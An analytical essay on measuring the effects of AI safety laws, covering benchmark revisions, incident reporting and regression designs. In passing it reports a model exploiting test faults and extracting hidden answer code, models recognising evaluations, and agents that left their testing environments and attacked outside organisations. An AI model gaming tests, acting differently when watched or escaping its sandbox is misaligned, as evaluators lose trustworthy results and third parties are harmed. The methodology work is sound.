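When METR changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, its estimate for GPT-4's March 2023 version fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. An evaluator who used the old figures before a law and the new ones after it would have found a sudden acceleration caused by the change of tasks.

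METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers them an improvement. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't make the two series comparable. The change was within the wide confidence intervals of most estimates, so an evaluator who checked only whether the intervals overlapped might have missed it.

Repairs to a test can have even larger effects on scores. SWE-bench is a coding test made from real faults in open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check it. In 2024 OpenAI asked software developers to screen the problems, then released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that excluded problems the developers had found unclear or unfair. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original problems and 33.2% of the screened ones.

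The screening didn't remove all the faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model could lose up to 16 percentage points on the full benchmark for correct work. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

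Test software can affect scores too. Suppose a testing organisation runs every company's models on the same standard software, and one model scores 60%. The same model scores 95% on software that uses its developer's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The lower score is fairer for comparing the model with other companies' models, but the higher one may be closer to what the developer's customers can achieve, which matters for risk. An evaluator can use either software, but must use the same one before and after the law takes effect.

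### New ways of scoring the same answers

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis. The software had added a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

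Suppose METR published a horizon of 300 minutes for a model before a law applied, then corrected it to 240. If the successor's horizon, calculated after the correction, is 300 minutes, an evaluator who uses the old figure for the first model will see no progress, when the horizon actually grew by 25%. METR publishes its data and code, so anyone can recalculate the whole series with one method. Evaluators should ask every organisation whose scores they use for its data and code too.

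As METR's tasks become too easy, its results depend more on such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. When METR counted all tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved its record. Other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%. METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty.

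Scoring also requires a decision about cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
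| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Applying the usual rule to every model wouldn't solve the problem either, because the rule affects a model's result more the more often it cheats, and Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of software. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Evaluators should choose the main rule before the results arrive, report results under the other rules too, and keep full records of each attempt so they can rescore old attempts if the rule changes.

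### Leaked tasks and models that recognise a test

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. This compounds the problem of faulty tests, because a model that has memorized the original programmer's fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. Scores may therefore rise as more models memorize the answers.

Comparing a model's results on public and private tasks can reveal leakage, but a fair comparison needs tasks of the same kind in both sets. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop could be a sign of leakage, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found another likely explanation. Almost all the difference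 came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, all of them public, in which a model has to make something run better or faster, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at that kind of work.

Models that recognise a test are harder to correct for. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on the two models, in which OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. Thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests become more misleading as models recognise more of them.

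The scores don't prove this, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently, but they can't show that safety stayed the same either. METR raises a related concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misconduct was fairly easy to see. If future models showed much less misconduct, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who found fewer violations in tests after a law took effect would have the same doubt. The best check is evidence from ordinary use, such as incidents a developer finds by monitoring its own internal use. METR received some of this evidence from OpenAI, but outsiders can rarely get it, and METR says that ordinary testing before release can't settle the question.

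### When equal steps on a scale are not equal gains

A measure can stay the same for years and still mislead if its units don't represent equal amounts of progress. METR presents time horizons in terms of doubling, which treats a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes as equal to one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that these rises are equal. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so the first rise is much easier than the second.

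Steady technical progress would then look fast while models moved through that range and slower afterwards. If a law began to apply just as models left the range, an interrupted time series would show a slowdown. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots of how human time relates to difficulty.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure with no comparable ceiling. It shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower values are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to use it as a shared basis for safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the proposal but objects that perplexity depends on the training data and on how a company divides text into tokens.

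Perplexity is e raised to the model's average prediction error per token, so it depends on how the company divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total prediction error on a text is 3,000. If the company divides the text into 1,500 tokens, the average error is 2.0 and the perplexity is e<sup>2.0</sup>, or 7.4. If it divides the same text into 1,200 longer tokens, the average error is 2.5 and the perplexity is 12.2, although the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve this part of the problem.

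The other objection, that perplexity covers only pretraining, is more serious. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Companies had made most of their progress in the training that follows pretraining. Perplexity measurements would be comparable over those years but would leave out much of what a regulator needs to know.

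### Indices of company conduct

An index of what companies disclose can drift in the same way as a test of what their models can do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data. The average score was 37 in the first edition (October 2023), 58 in the second (May 2024) and 40 in the third (December 2025).

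The first two editions used the same indicators but collected the evidence differently. The researchers searched for public information in 2023. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and the developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the 21-point rise therefore reflected information that was new to the public, but the researchers' request had prompted those disclosures. If a transparency law had taken effect that winter, an evaluator might have credited it with the whole rise.

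The fall to 40 is harder to interpret because the third edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some companies may have become more secretive, but the averages alone can't show how much of the 18-point fall came from companies' conduct.

This edition appeared in the month before California's law began to apply, so it is a natural baseline. Evaluators should compare it with later editions only on indicators whose wording and scoring rules have not changed, and only for companies that appear in both. They can then apply the new indicators to archived documents from the earlier year. This is an advantage over testing models, since a document from 2025 can still be scored in 2030. But a company may leave something out of a report because nobody asked about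 it, so missing information on a new indicator is weaker evidence of secrecy in an old report than in a new one.

### How a reporting duty changes the number of incidents

When a law requires companies to report incidents, it changes the instrument on the day it begins to apply. The number of recorded incidents depends on how many occur and on how many of them companies detect and report:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that companies detect and report

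Suppose 40 serious incidents occur in a year, and companies voluntarily report a quarter of them. The record shows 10. The next year a law makes reporting compulsory, and the share rises to three quarters. The record now shows 30, although just as many incidents occurred. Even if the law halved actual incidents to 20, the record would show 15, which is 50% more than before the law, and a critic could claim that the law had failed. The GDPR also changed the data that its evaluators used.

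Reporting deadlines can affect incident counts too. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, so New York may receive more early reports of events that later prove harmless. Counts can also keep rising for years as companies get better at detecting incidents.

One solution is to estimate the total number of incidents from two separate lists, a method biologists use to count animals. In the example, suppose journalists compile their own list of 12 incidents in each year. Before the law, 3 of the 12 also appear in the companies' voluntary reports. This suggests that companies report 25% of all incidents, so the 10 reported incidents imply a total of 10 / 0.25 = 40. After the law, 9 of the 12 appear in the official record, which suggests that the record covers 75% of all incidents. The estimated total is then 30 / 0.75 = 40, the same as before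 the law, even though the record has tripled.

The method assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than other incidents to be on the second. The law could break this assumption, because if the state publishes its reports, journalists will take incidents from them and the two lists will overlap more. The evaluator will then overestimate the share of incidents that companies report and underestimate the total, and may conclude that the law reduced harm when it didn't. The journalists' list should therefore include only incidents that they learned about independently of the state's reports. With so few incidents, the estimate would also be very uncertain.

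Another option is to count only events that would have become public anyway, such as deaths or long failures of essential services, because a reporting duty hardly affects these counts. Such events are likely to be few, though, and a law could prevent many smaller incidents without changing the count of serious ones.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Evaluators can't stop organisations from revising their tests, but they can prepare for it. Before the law applies, they should reserve a fixed set of test items, along with the scoring rules and the test software. If an AI model marks the answers, they should keep that exact model too, which is easiest if its weights are open. The set should include items that no current model can solve, or newer models will soon get nearly everything right. Evaluators should also keep the items private, because developers could otherwise train on them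 by accident or on purpose.

When a better test appears, evaluators should run both the old and new versions on the same models for a time. METR did this in January 2026, and it also separated the effect of its new software, Inspect, from that of its new tasks. It first ran the old tasks with five models in both Inspect and the old software, Vivaria. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. METR then ran the new tasks with three models, and the two programs gave nearly the same results. It concluded that most of the revision's effect came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

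Evaluators also need to re-test older models. METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series. The others were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software, or had never been close to the frontier. METR ran two models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them. For the oldest models, it kept the earlier estimates and joined them to the new ones. The joined series has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old series, but its estimates come from two sets of tasks. Evaluators should ask developers to keep retired models available for research, and should include open-weight models in every round, since nobody can withdraw those.

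With these data, an evaluator can estimate a statistical link between the two versions. Suppose the average safety score of leading models rises from 40 to 55 in the period when a law takes effect, but the second score comes from a new version of the test. Several models have taken both versions, and on average the new version reads 12 points higher. The corrected change is:

55 − 40 − 12 = 3 points

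All three numbers are uncertain. If their standard errors are 2 for each score and 3 for the link, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the result is:

√(2² + 2² + 3²) = √17 ≈ 4.1 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +11, so the data are consistent with a substantial improvement or a moderate decline. Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported a 15-point rise, with an interval from about 9 to 21, and been confident of a large effect.

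Testing the earlier models directly on the new version would be better, because the evaluator would no longer need the link. If they averaged 52 on it, the change would again be 3 points, and with a standard error of 2 for each score, its standard error would be √8, or about 2.8. Using several links in a row adds more error. If the test changes every year for three years, and each link has a standard error of 3, the standard error of the total change rises to √35, or about 5.9 points.

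A simple link adds the same number of points to every score. That can't be right near the ends of the scale, since a model with 95 points on the old version can't gain another 12 out of 100. Statisticians therefore often use item-response theory, which gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

If enough models have taken more than one test, a computer can estimate all these numbers together and place the models on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks with a statistical framework of this kind, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses it. This method assumes that a single ability explains the results on all the tests. That is a reasonable approximation for general capability but much less so for safety, because a company can train a model to refuse requests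 about weapons without changing its answers about finance.

### Tests that follow new laws

Some researchers now deliberately change their tests whenever legislators act. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) describes a safety test that searches 16 sources of laws and policies for new rules and writes dangerous requests to match them. The 2024 version covered 314 risks, and the new one adds 21, including theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. Naphade also had AI models rewrite all the old requests because newer models had learned to refuse them.

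Naphade then ran both versions on 14 models in English, with the same AI model as judge. A score of 1 means that the model refused every request. Scores were on average 0.06 lower on the new version, but the difference varied greatly between models:

| Model | 2024 version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
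| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |

Subtracting the average difference from Kimi K2's old score predicts 0.75 on the new version, well above the actual 0.62. Kimi K2 looks much safer than Llama 3.3 70B on the old version but slightly less safe on the new one. Across the 14 models, the differences between versions have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is larger than the average difference. Adjusting scores by the average difference might be good enough for the average of many models, but not for judging a single company.

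GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions because their developers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. Their scores therefore don't show which version is harder, and without them the average difference is 0.07. Filters also complicate the use of archived models. If the developer of GPT-5.5 updates its filter, a later test will measure the new filter, even if the model is the same.

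Results are even harder to compare over time when the test adapts to the model. *AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several AI agents to turn a legal text into detailed rules and write questions for each rule. After every round, one agent studies the model's failures and another writes harder questions aimed at the same weaknesses. GPT-5's safety rate on questions from the EU AI Act fell from 72.50% to 36.36% over successive rounds, even though the model hadn't changed. This method helps developers find faults, but each model ends up with questions designed for its own weaknesses, so the final rates can't be compared between companies or years.

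A test written before a law may leave out the conduct that the law was meant to change. The 2024 version of AIR-BENCH, for example, had no separate category for theft of model weights. But questions based on a law's text have no baseline, because they can't be written until the text exists. An evaluator can report the old and new categories separately, using the old ones to track the long-term trend and the new ones to assess the new duties. Running the new questions on older models can provide the missing baseline. The best time to do this is after the law is signed but before it applies, while the models from that period are still in use.

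## Separating the law's effect from the arrival of new models

Comparable measurements can show that incidents rose or fell after a law began to apply, but a new model may have caused the change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that in the year after California passed SB 53, its frontier AI law, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These risks had previously been hypothetical. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore show an increase in serious incidents under the law, although hardly anyone would blame a transparency law for them. Incidents may likewise fall when a better-behaved model replaces an older one.

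### A regression with terms for the law and the model

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the design with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, it estimates that admissions fell by 11% when the ban began. Hospitals had also been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which may have changed how many events doctors diagnosed. The regression's trend term can largely absorb a gradual change like this but not a sudden event close to the date of the law, so the evaluator has to add a separate term for such an event.

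For an AI law and one new model generation (a main model that replaces the previous one), the regression is:

Y<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>L<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>M<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

Here t is the month number and Y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome in that month, such as incidents per million uses. β<sub>0</sub> is the level at the start of the series, and β<sub>1</sub> is the existing monthly trend. L<sub>t</sub> is 0 before the law applies and 1 afterwards, so β<sub>2</sub> is the law's effect. M<sub>t</sub> is 0 before the new model is in use and 1 afterwards, so β<sub>3</sub> is the new model's effect. The term e<sub>t</sub> covers everything else, including chance.

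Suppose the incident rate starts at 20 per million uses and falls by 0.2 a month. The law lowers the rate by 4 from month 13, and a new model raises it by 6 from month 14. The expected rate is then 20 − 2.6 − 4 = 13.4 in month 13 and 20 − 2.8 − 4 + 6 = 19.2 in month 14. Without the law, the expected rate in month 14 would have been 23.2.

This version assumes that the law and the model each move the rate once, by a fixed amount. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, gives a regression for two interventions in which each can also change the slope. But an evaluator can't estimate a slope from a single measurement, so if only one month separates the law from the release, they can't tell whether the law's effect was growing before the new model arrived.

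The evaluator should choose a regression before seeing the results, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend. If the law's effect and the new model's effect can each be a step, a slope or a delayed step, there are nine possible regressions. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive if the law had no effect. The nine regressions use the same data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

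### A release one month after the law

Suppose the evaluator has 24 monthly observations, the law applies from month 13, and the new model is in use from month 14. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the trend and estimate only the two step changes. The data then contain twelve months with neither the law nor the new model, one month with the law alone, and eleven months with both. Month 13 is the only one that shows the law without the new model, so the estimate of the law's effect is:

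estimated β<sub>2</sub> = Y<sub>13</sub> − average of Y<sub>1</sub> to Y<sub>12</sub>

The last eleven months add nothing to this estimate, because the regression needs them for the model's effect. If σ² is the variance of the random variation in each month, and the months are independent, the variance of the estimate is:

with the model term: σ²(1 + 1/12) = 1.083σ²

without the model term: σ²(1/12 + 1/12) = 0.167σ²

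Including a term for the arrival of new models makes the variance of the law's estimated effect 6.5 times as large. If monthly rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 either side of the estimate without the term and 6.1 with it. The evaluator could detect a true reduction of 4 without the term, but probably not with it.

Leaving out the model term gives a precise but biased estimate of the law's effect, because the estimate then includes some of the new model's effect. In the example, the law lowers the rate by 4 in all twelve later months and the model raises it by 6 in eleven of them. The estimate would be −4 + 6 × 11/12 = +1.5, so a law that reduced incidents would appear to have increased them.

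The longer the gap between the law and the release, the less precision the model term costs:

| Gap between law and release | Variance compared with a regression without the model term |
|---|---|
| None | No separate estimate is possible |
| 1 month | 6.5 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 times |

The same figures apply if the model comes first. Adding a trend to both regressions changes the variances for the one-month gap to 1.25σ² and 0.67σ². Their ratio falls to 1.9, but only because the trend makes the simpler regression much less precise. Weekly data don't help much either, because the four or five weekly figures in a month vary more than the monthly one and together contain about the same information.

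Health researchers face this problem when governments adopt several policies together. *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate* (Matthay, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) examined 502 policies in 13 databases, on subjects from family leave to firearms. For 65% of the policies, the other policies in the same database explained more than 90% of the variation in when and where the policy applied. In simulations, this overlap raised the variance of the estimated effects by a median factor of 57. In a linear regression, overlap raises the variance by a factor of 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation in the law term that the other terms explain. In the example, R² is about 0.85, which gives the factor of 6.5.

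Those 24 months would also contain more than one release. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models at their current pace, giving every version its own term would require about ten terms for each company. The evaluator would then have to estimate 13 numbers from 24 observations. Grouping similar versions into generations reduces the number of terms, but the evaluator has to decide which versions belong together, and should do so before looking at the incident data.

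Usage data can improve the estimate. People rarely switch to a new model all at once, so M<sub>t</sub> can be the new model's share of use instead of 0 or 1. If that share is 20% in month 14, 40% in month 15, 60% in month 16 and 80% from month 17 onwards, the factor of 6.5 falls to about 3.8, because in the early months the law applies in full while the new model handles only part of the traffic. This assumes that the model's effect on the total is proportional to its share, which may be wrong if the most adventurous customers switch first.

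A law whose effect builds up slowly is harder to evaluate. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating US state policies, recommends estimating how an effect changes over time if a single average would hide the change. Suppose the law does nothing in its first month, while companies are still hiring staff, and lowers the rate by 4 from the second month, which in the example is also the new model's first. The regression then estimates the law's effect as zero and the new model's effect as 4 lower than it really is, making the model look safer than it is.

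Evaluators can find out in advance how serious these problems will be. For its *Concurrent Policies Simulation Tool*, RAND, an American research organisation, took annual opioid death rates for the 50 states from 1999 to 2016 and added the effects of two invented policies. Because RAND knew the true effects, it could test how well common statistical models recovered them. Evaluators of an AI law could likewise add an invented effect to existing incident data, with a model release one, three or six months later. A regression that can't recover an invented reduction of 4 would also miss a real one of that size.

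### When people move to a riskier model

Model turnover can also hide a law's effect within a simple total. Take an invented example in which everybody uses the same model at first, and it causes 10 incidents per million uses. A law then cuts the rate of every model by a fifth. The old model's rate falls to 8, but it keeps only 20% of use. A new, more capable model takes the other 80% and has 14 incidents per million uses. The total rate is:

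0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 14 = 12.8

Incidents have risen from 10 to 12.8 per million uses, although the law cut each model's rate by a fifth. Without the law, the old model's rate would have stayed at 10, and the new model's would have been 17.5 instead of 14. Since the old model accounts for 20% of uses and the new one for 80%, the overall rate would have been 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 17.5 = 16. The law therefore prevented 3.2 incidents per million uses.

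But nobody observes the 17.5, because the new model didn't exist before the law and existed afterward only with whatever safeguards the law produced. The figure is known here only because the example assumes the law cut every rate by a fifth, which is what an evaluator would be trying to find out.

If the missing rate were known, the evaluator could divide the change into a part within models and a part from the changing mix:

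change in total = Σ s<sub>1</sub>(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub>) + Σ (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>)r<sub>0</sub>

For each model, s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>1</sub> are its shares of use before and after the law. r<sub>1</sub> is its rate with the law, r<sub>0</sub> is its rate without the law, and Σ means adding up over all the models. In the example:

within models: 0.2 × (8 − 10) + 0.8 × (14 − 17.5) = −0.4 − 2.8 = −3.2

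mix of models: (0.2 − 1) × 10 + (0.8 − 0) × 17.5 = −8 + 14 = +6

The law reduced the total by 3.2 and the move to a riskier model raised it by 6, which together give the observed rise of 2.8. This split also assumes that the law didn't affect how many people switched models. If the law delayed the new model or persuaded cautious customers to stay with the old one, it also caused part of the change in the mix.

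With only observed rates, the evaluator can split the rise as in the example of newly covered developers, into the old model's improvement and the newcomer's effect:

(8 − 10) + 0.8 × (14 − 8) = −2 + 4.8 = +2.8

This correctly describes what happened, but it is less useful for judging the law. The 4.8 combines the risk that came with the new model and the law's reduction of that risk. Most of the law's benefit is in that reduction, so the calculation hides it in a number that looks entirely bad.

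It is better to show how the conclusion depends on the missing rate:

| Assumed rate of the new model without the law | Total without the law | Effect of the law on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.6 | +1.2 |
| 14 | 13.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.5 | 16.0 | −3.2 |
| 20 | 18.0 | −5.2 |

The law reduced the total if the new model's rate would have been above 13.5 without it. Engineers could investigate this by, for example, testing the new model with the old model's safeguards to see how much more often it causes harm. The result would probably overestimate the rate without the law, because the developer might have strengthened the safeguards for a more capable model anyway.

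Even the simpler calculation needs incident rates for each model, which California's official figures may not provide. The Act's text, as copied by AGORA, requires the state's reporting system to collect an incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, but not which model was involved. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly report containing only anonymised, aggregated information, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. Evaluators should therefore ask the state's Office of Emergency Services to record the model in every case, and to release totals by model generation where this would not identify a company.

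Evaluators also need to decide what counts as a use. One use may be a short question to an older model, or a newer model working as an agent on a company's computers for six hours. The newer model could have more incidents per use but fewer per hour of work. If a release changes what people do with AI, evaluators should compare incident rates for the same kind of task, or the change in tasks will look like a change in safety.

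### What happened around the legal dates

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. That left only one full month, January, with the law in force and neither model in use, as in the 24-month example.

A company that released no new or substantially modified frontier model in January had no transparency report to publish that month, so a regression that relied on January would test the law before one of its main duties applied. That duty began to apply in February, when the new models came out. For transparency reports, it makes more sense to compare the February releases with earlier releases than to compare January with December.

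Several duties also began on the same day. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations in the Act. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), another California law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, has the same starting date. The law term in a regression would measure the combined effect of all these duties. Matthay and colleagues suggest evaluating policies as a set if they always arrive together, which is reasonable for the six duties in one Act. A combined estimate for the Act and the release of Claude Opus 4.6 would be much less useful, because a legislature deciding whether to repeal the Act needs to know the effect of the Act alone.

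On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, and on 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The attack makes July a poor baseline, and the data from September onward include another model. If OpenAI tightened its controls in August, the reason might be the threat of fines, embarrassment over the attack or preparation for the release. The attack may also have led other developers to check their own systems.

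The same thing happened a year earlier, when the EU's rules for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. A major model came out within five weeks after each of the three dates. The leading model changes about every seven weeks, so evaluators should expect the same with future laws.

An evaluator of AI laws should look for a law that takes effect in the middle of a long gap between one developer's releases. The gap would provide several months of data before the next model arrived, though it would not make the law's effect certain. *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave* describes a similar problem in separating the effects of seven kinds of measures that German states took against the pandemic. No state introduced contact restrictions first, so there was no way to observe their effect without an earlier measure in place.

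Incidents involving models can also lead to new rules. On 18 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend stricter rules, including outside safety evaluators at AI companies and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) presents the order as a response to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other organisations. California also adopted two laws on independent AI audits that month, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

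If legislators act after an unusually bad month, the next months will probably be better even if the new rules do nothing. Suppose incidents average 10 a month and vary between 4 and 16 by chance. A state that adopts a rule after a month with 16 can expect about 10 in the next, and comparing the two months would make it look as if the rule had cut incidents by 6. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A long baseline reduces the problem because one bad month has little weight in it. The problem is also smaller for the EU's fining powers, because the EU set their start date in 2024 and couldn't have chosen it in response to the attack.

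Official counts may miss such events. California's Act defines a critical safety incident mainly by its consequences, such as death or bodily injury after a developer loses control of a model. The Act also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Jefferson Public Radio describes this as a high bar and reports that Newsom wants to add incidents like the recent attacks. If the state does so, the number of reports will rise because the definition has changed.

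### Following one model across the date

The most direct way to remove the effect of new models is to measure only a model that people used both before and after the law took effect. Any change then can't be due to a different model, and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate how risky the model's successor would have been.

But the people who use the old model may change when a new one appears. In the invented example, the old model's rate fell from 10 to 8. Suppose 80% of its original use was routine work with a rate of 8 and 20% was experimental work with a rate of 18, for an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18 = 10. If all the experimental users move to the new model, the old model's rate falls to 8 even if the law has no effect. The evaluator can reduce this problem by following the same customers throughout and checking that they still give the model the same kinds of work.

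A model's age can also bias the comparison in the other direction. People who want to misuse a model find and publish more ways around its safeguards the longer it is available. Its incident rate may then rise even though the model is unchanged and the law did not cause the increase. To correct for this, the evaluator would need to know how incident rates usually change over a model's life, but few models have been in wide use long enough to show this.

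The law may also have little effect on an old model. California requires transparency reports only for new or substantially modified models, and the EU gave models already on the market two more years to comply. If the developer changes neither the model nor its safeguards, repeated tests will give much the same result even if the law has greatly changed how the company builds its next model. Following one model therefore works well for studying duties that affect existing products, such as monitoring and incident response, but poorly for duties that apply before a release, so finding no change should not count as evidence that those pre-release duties failed.

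### Counting time in releases

Evaluators can also count releases instead of months. For example, they can compare the first 30 days after each of the last four releases before the law took effect with the first 30 days after each of the first four releases afterward. This compares models at the same age. It also suits duties companies carry out once per release, because months without a release no longer count as observations.

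The drawback of measuring time in releases is that releases are few and come at irregular intervals. A minor update also counts as one step, the same as a new generation. Outside events don't follow the release cycle, so an attack that occurs one week after one company's release may come two months after another's.

The law can also change the time between releases. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days, and each release causes 30 incidents while users and attackers discover its weaknesses. That is about 183 incidents a year. If the law leads the developer to test for longer and release a model every 90 days, and each release still causes 30 incidents, the count per release stays the same but the yearly count falls by a third, to about 122. Slower releases may be a benefit or a drawback of the law, depending on what the models are good for. Either way, an analysis by release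 should always include the number of days between releases and the number of incidents per year.

### Adjusting for capability

An evaluator can also replace the separate model terms with a single measure of how capable the models are:

Y<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>L<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>C<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

C<sub>t</sub> is the average capability of the models in use in month t, weighted by their shares of use. β<sub>3</sub> is now the change in the outcome for each extra point of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one possible measure of capability. This version uses a single term however many models are released, and it distinguishes a minor update from a large advance.

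Capability may itself respond to the law, however. A developer might remove data on dangerous pathogens from the training material, or postpone a stronger model until its safeguards are ready. Suppose each index point adds 0.5 incidents per million uses. The law leads the developer to add a better filter, which prevents 2 incidents, and to release a model that is 4 points less capable than planned, which prevents another 2. The full effect is:

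−2 + (−4 × 0.5) = −4

The regression with C<sub>t</sub> gives an estimate of only −2 because it compares models of equal capability, which leaves out the part of the law's effect that came from holding capability back. The estimate measures whether safeguards improved at a given level of capability, not how many incidents the law prevented in total. Reporting the results with and without the adjustment would show both, but the difference between them is the law's effect through capability only if nothing else changed capability at the same time.

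This concern is smaller for a model that a developer finished training before the bill was introduced. The law could have influenced that model's safeguards and release date, but hardly its capability. An evaluator with records of when training ended could check whether the result holds for these models alone. There may be only one or two such models, since training schedules are short and legislatures discuss bills for months.

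Capability rises almost every month, so C<sub>t</sub> and the time trend rise together, and the regression can't easily separate their effects. The models before and after the law may not overlap in capability, as with Anthropic's last Opus model before California's law and the first one after it. The estimate then depends on assuming that risk continues to rise in a straight line between and beyond their scores. If a model becomes much more dangerous once it can complete an attack without help, a straight line will understate the risk it would have posed without the law, and so understate the law's benefit.

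Smaller models can fill part of the gap, because a cheap model from 2026 may be about as capable as a leading model from 2025. But people may use the cheaper model for simpler tasks, and it may fall below the law's compute threshold. A general index also measures particular dangers imperfectly, since a model can improve a lot at mathematics without getting better at attacking computers. For a study of cyber incidents, a test of cyber skills would be better for C<sub>t</sub>, provided its scores stay comparable over time.

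### Testing dates on which no law changed

A regression may show a large change when a law takes effect simply because large changes are common in the data. To check this, the evaluator repeats the analysis as if the law had begun on other dates, known as placebo dates. If many dates when no law changed produce similarly large estimates, the estimate for the real date is not unusual.

The evaluator can express this as a probability:

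p = (1 + number of placebo dates with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of placebo dates)

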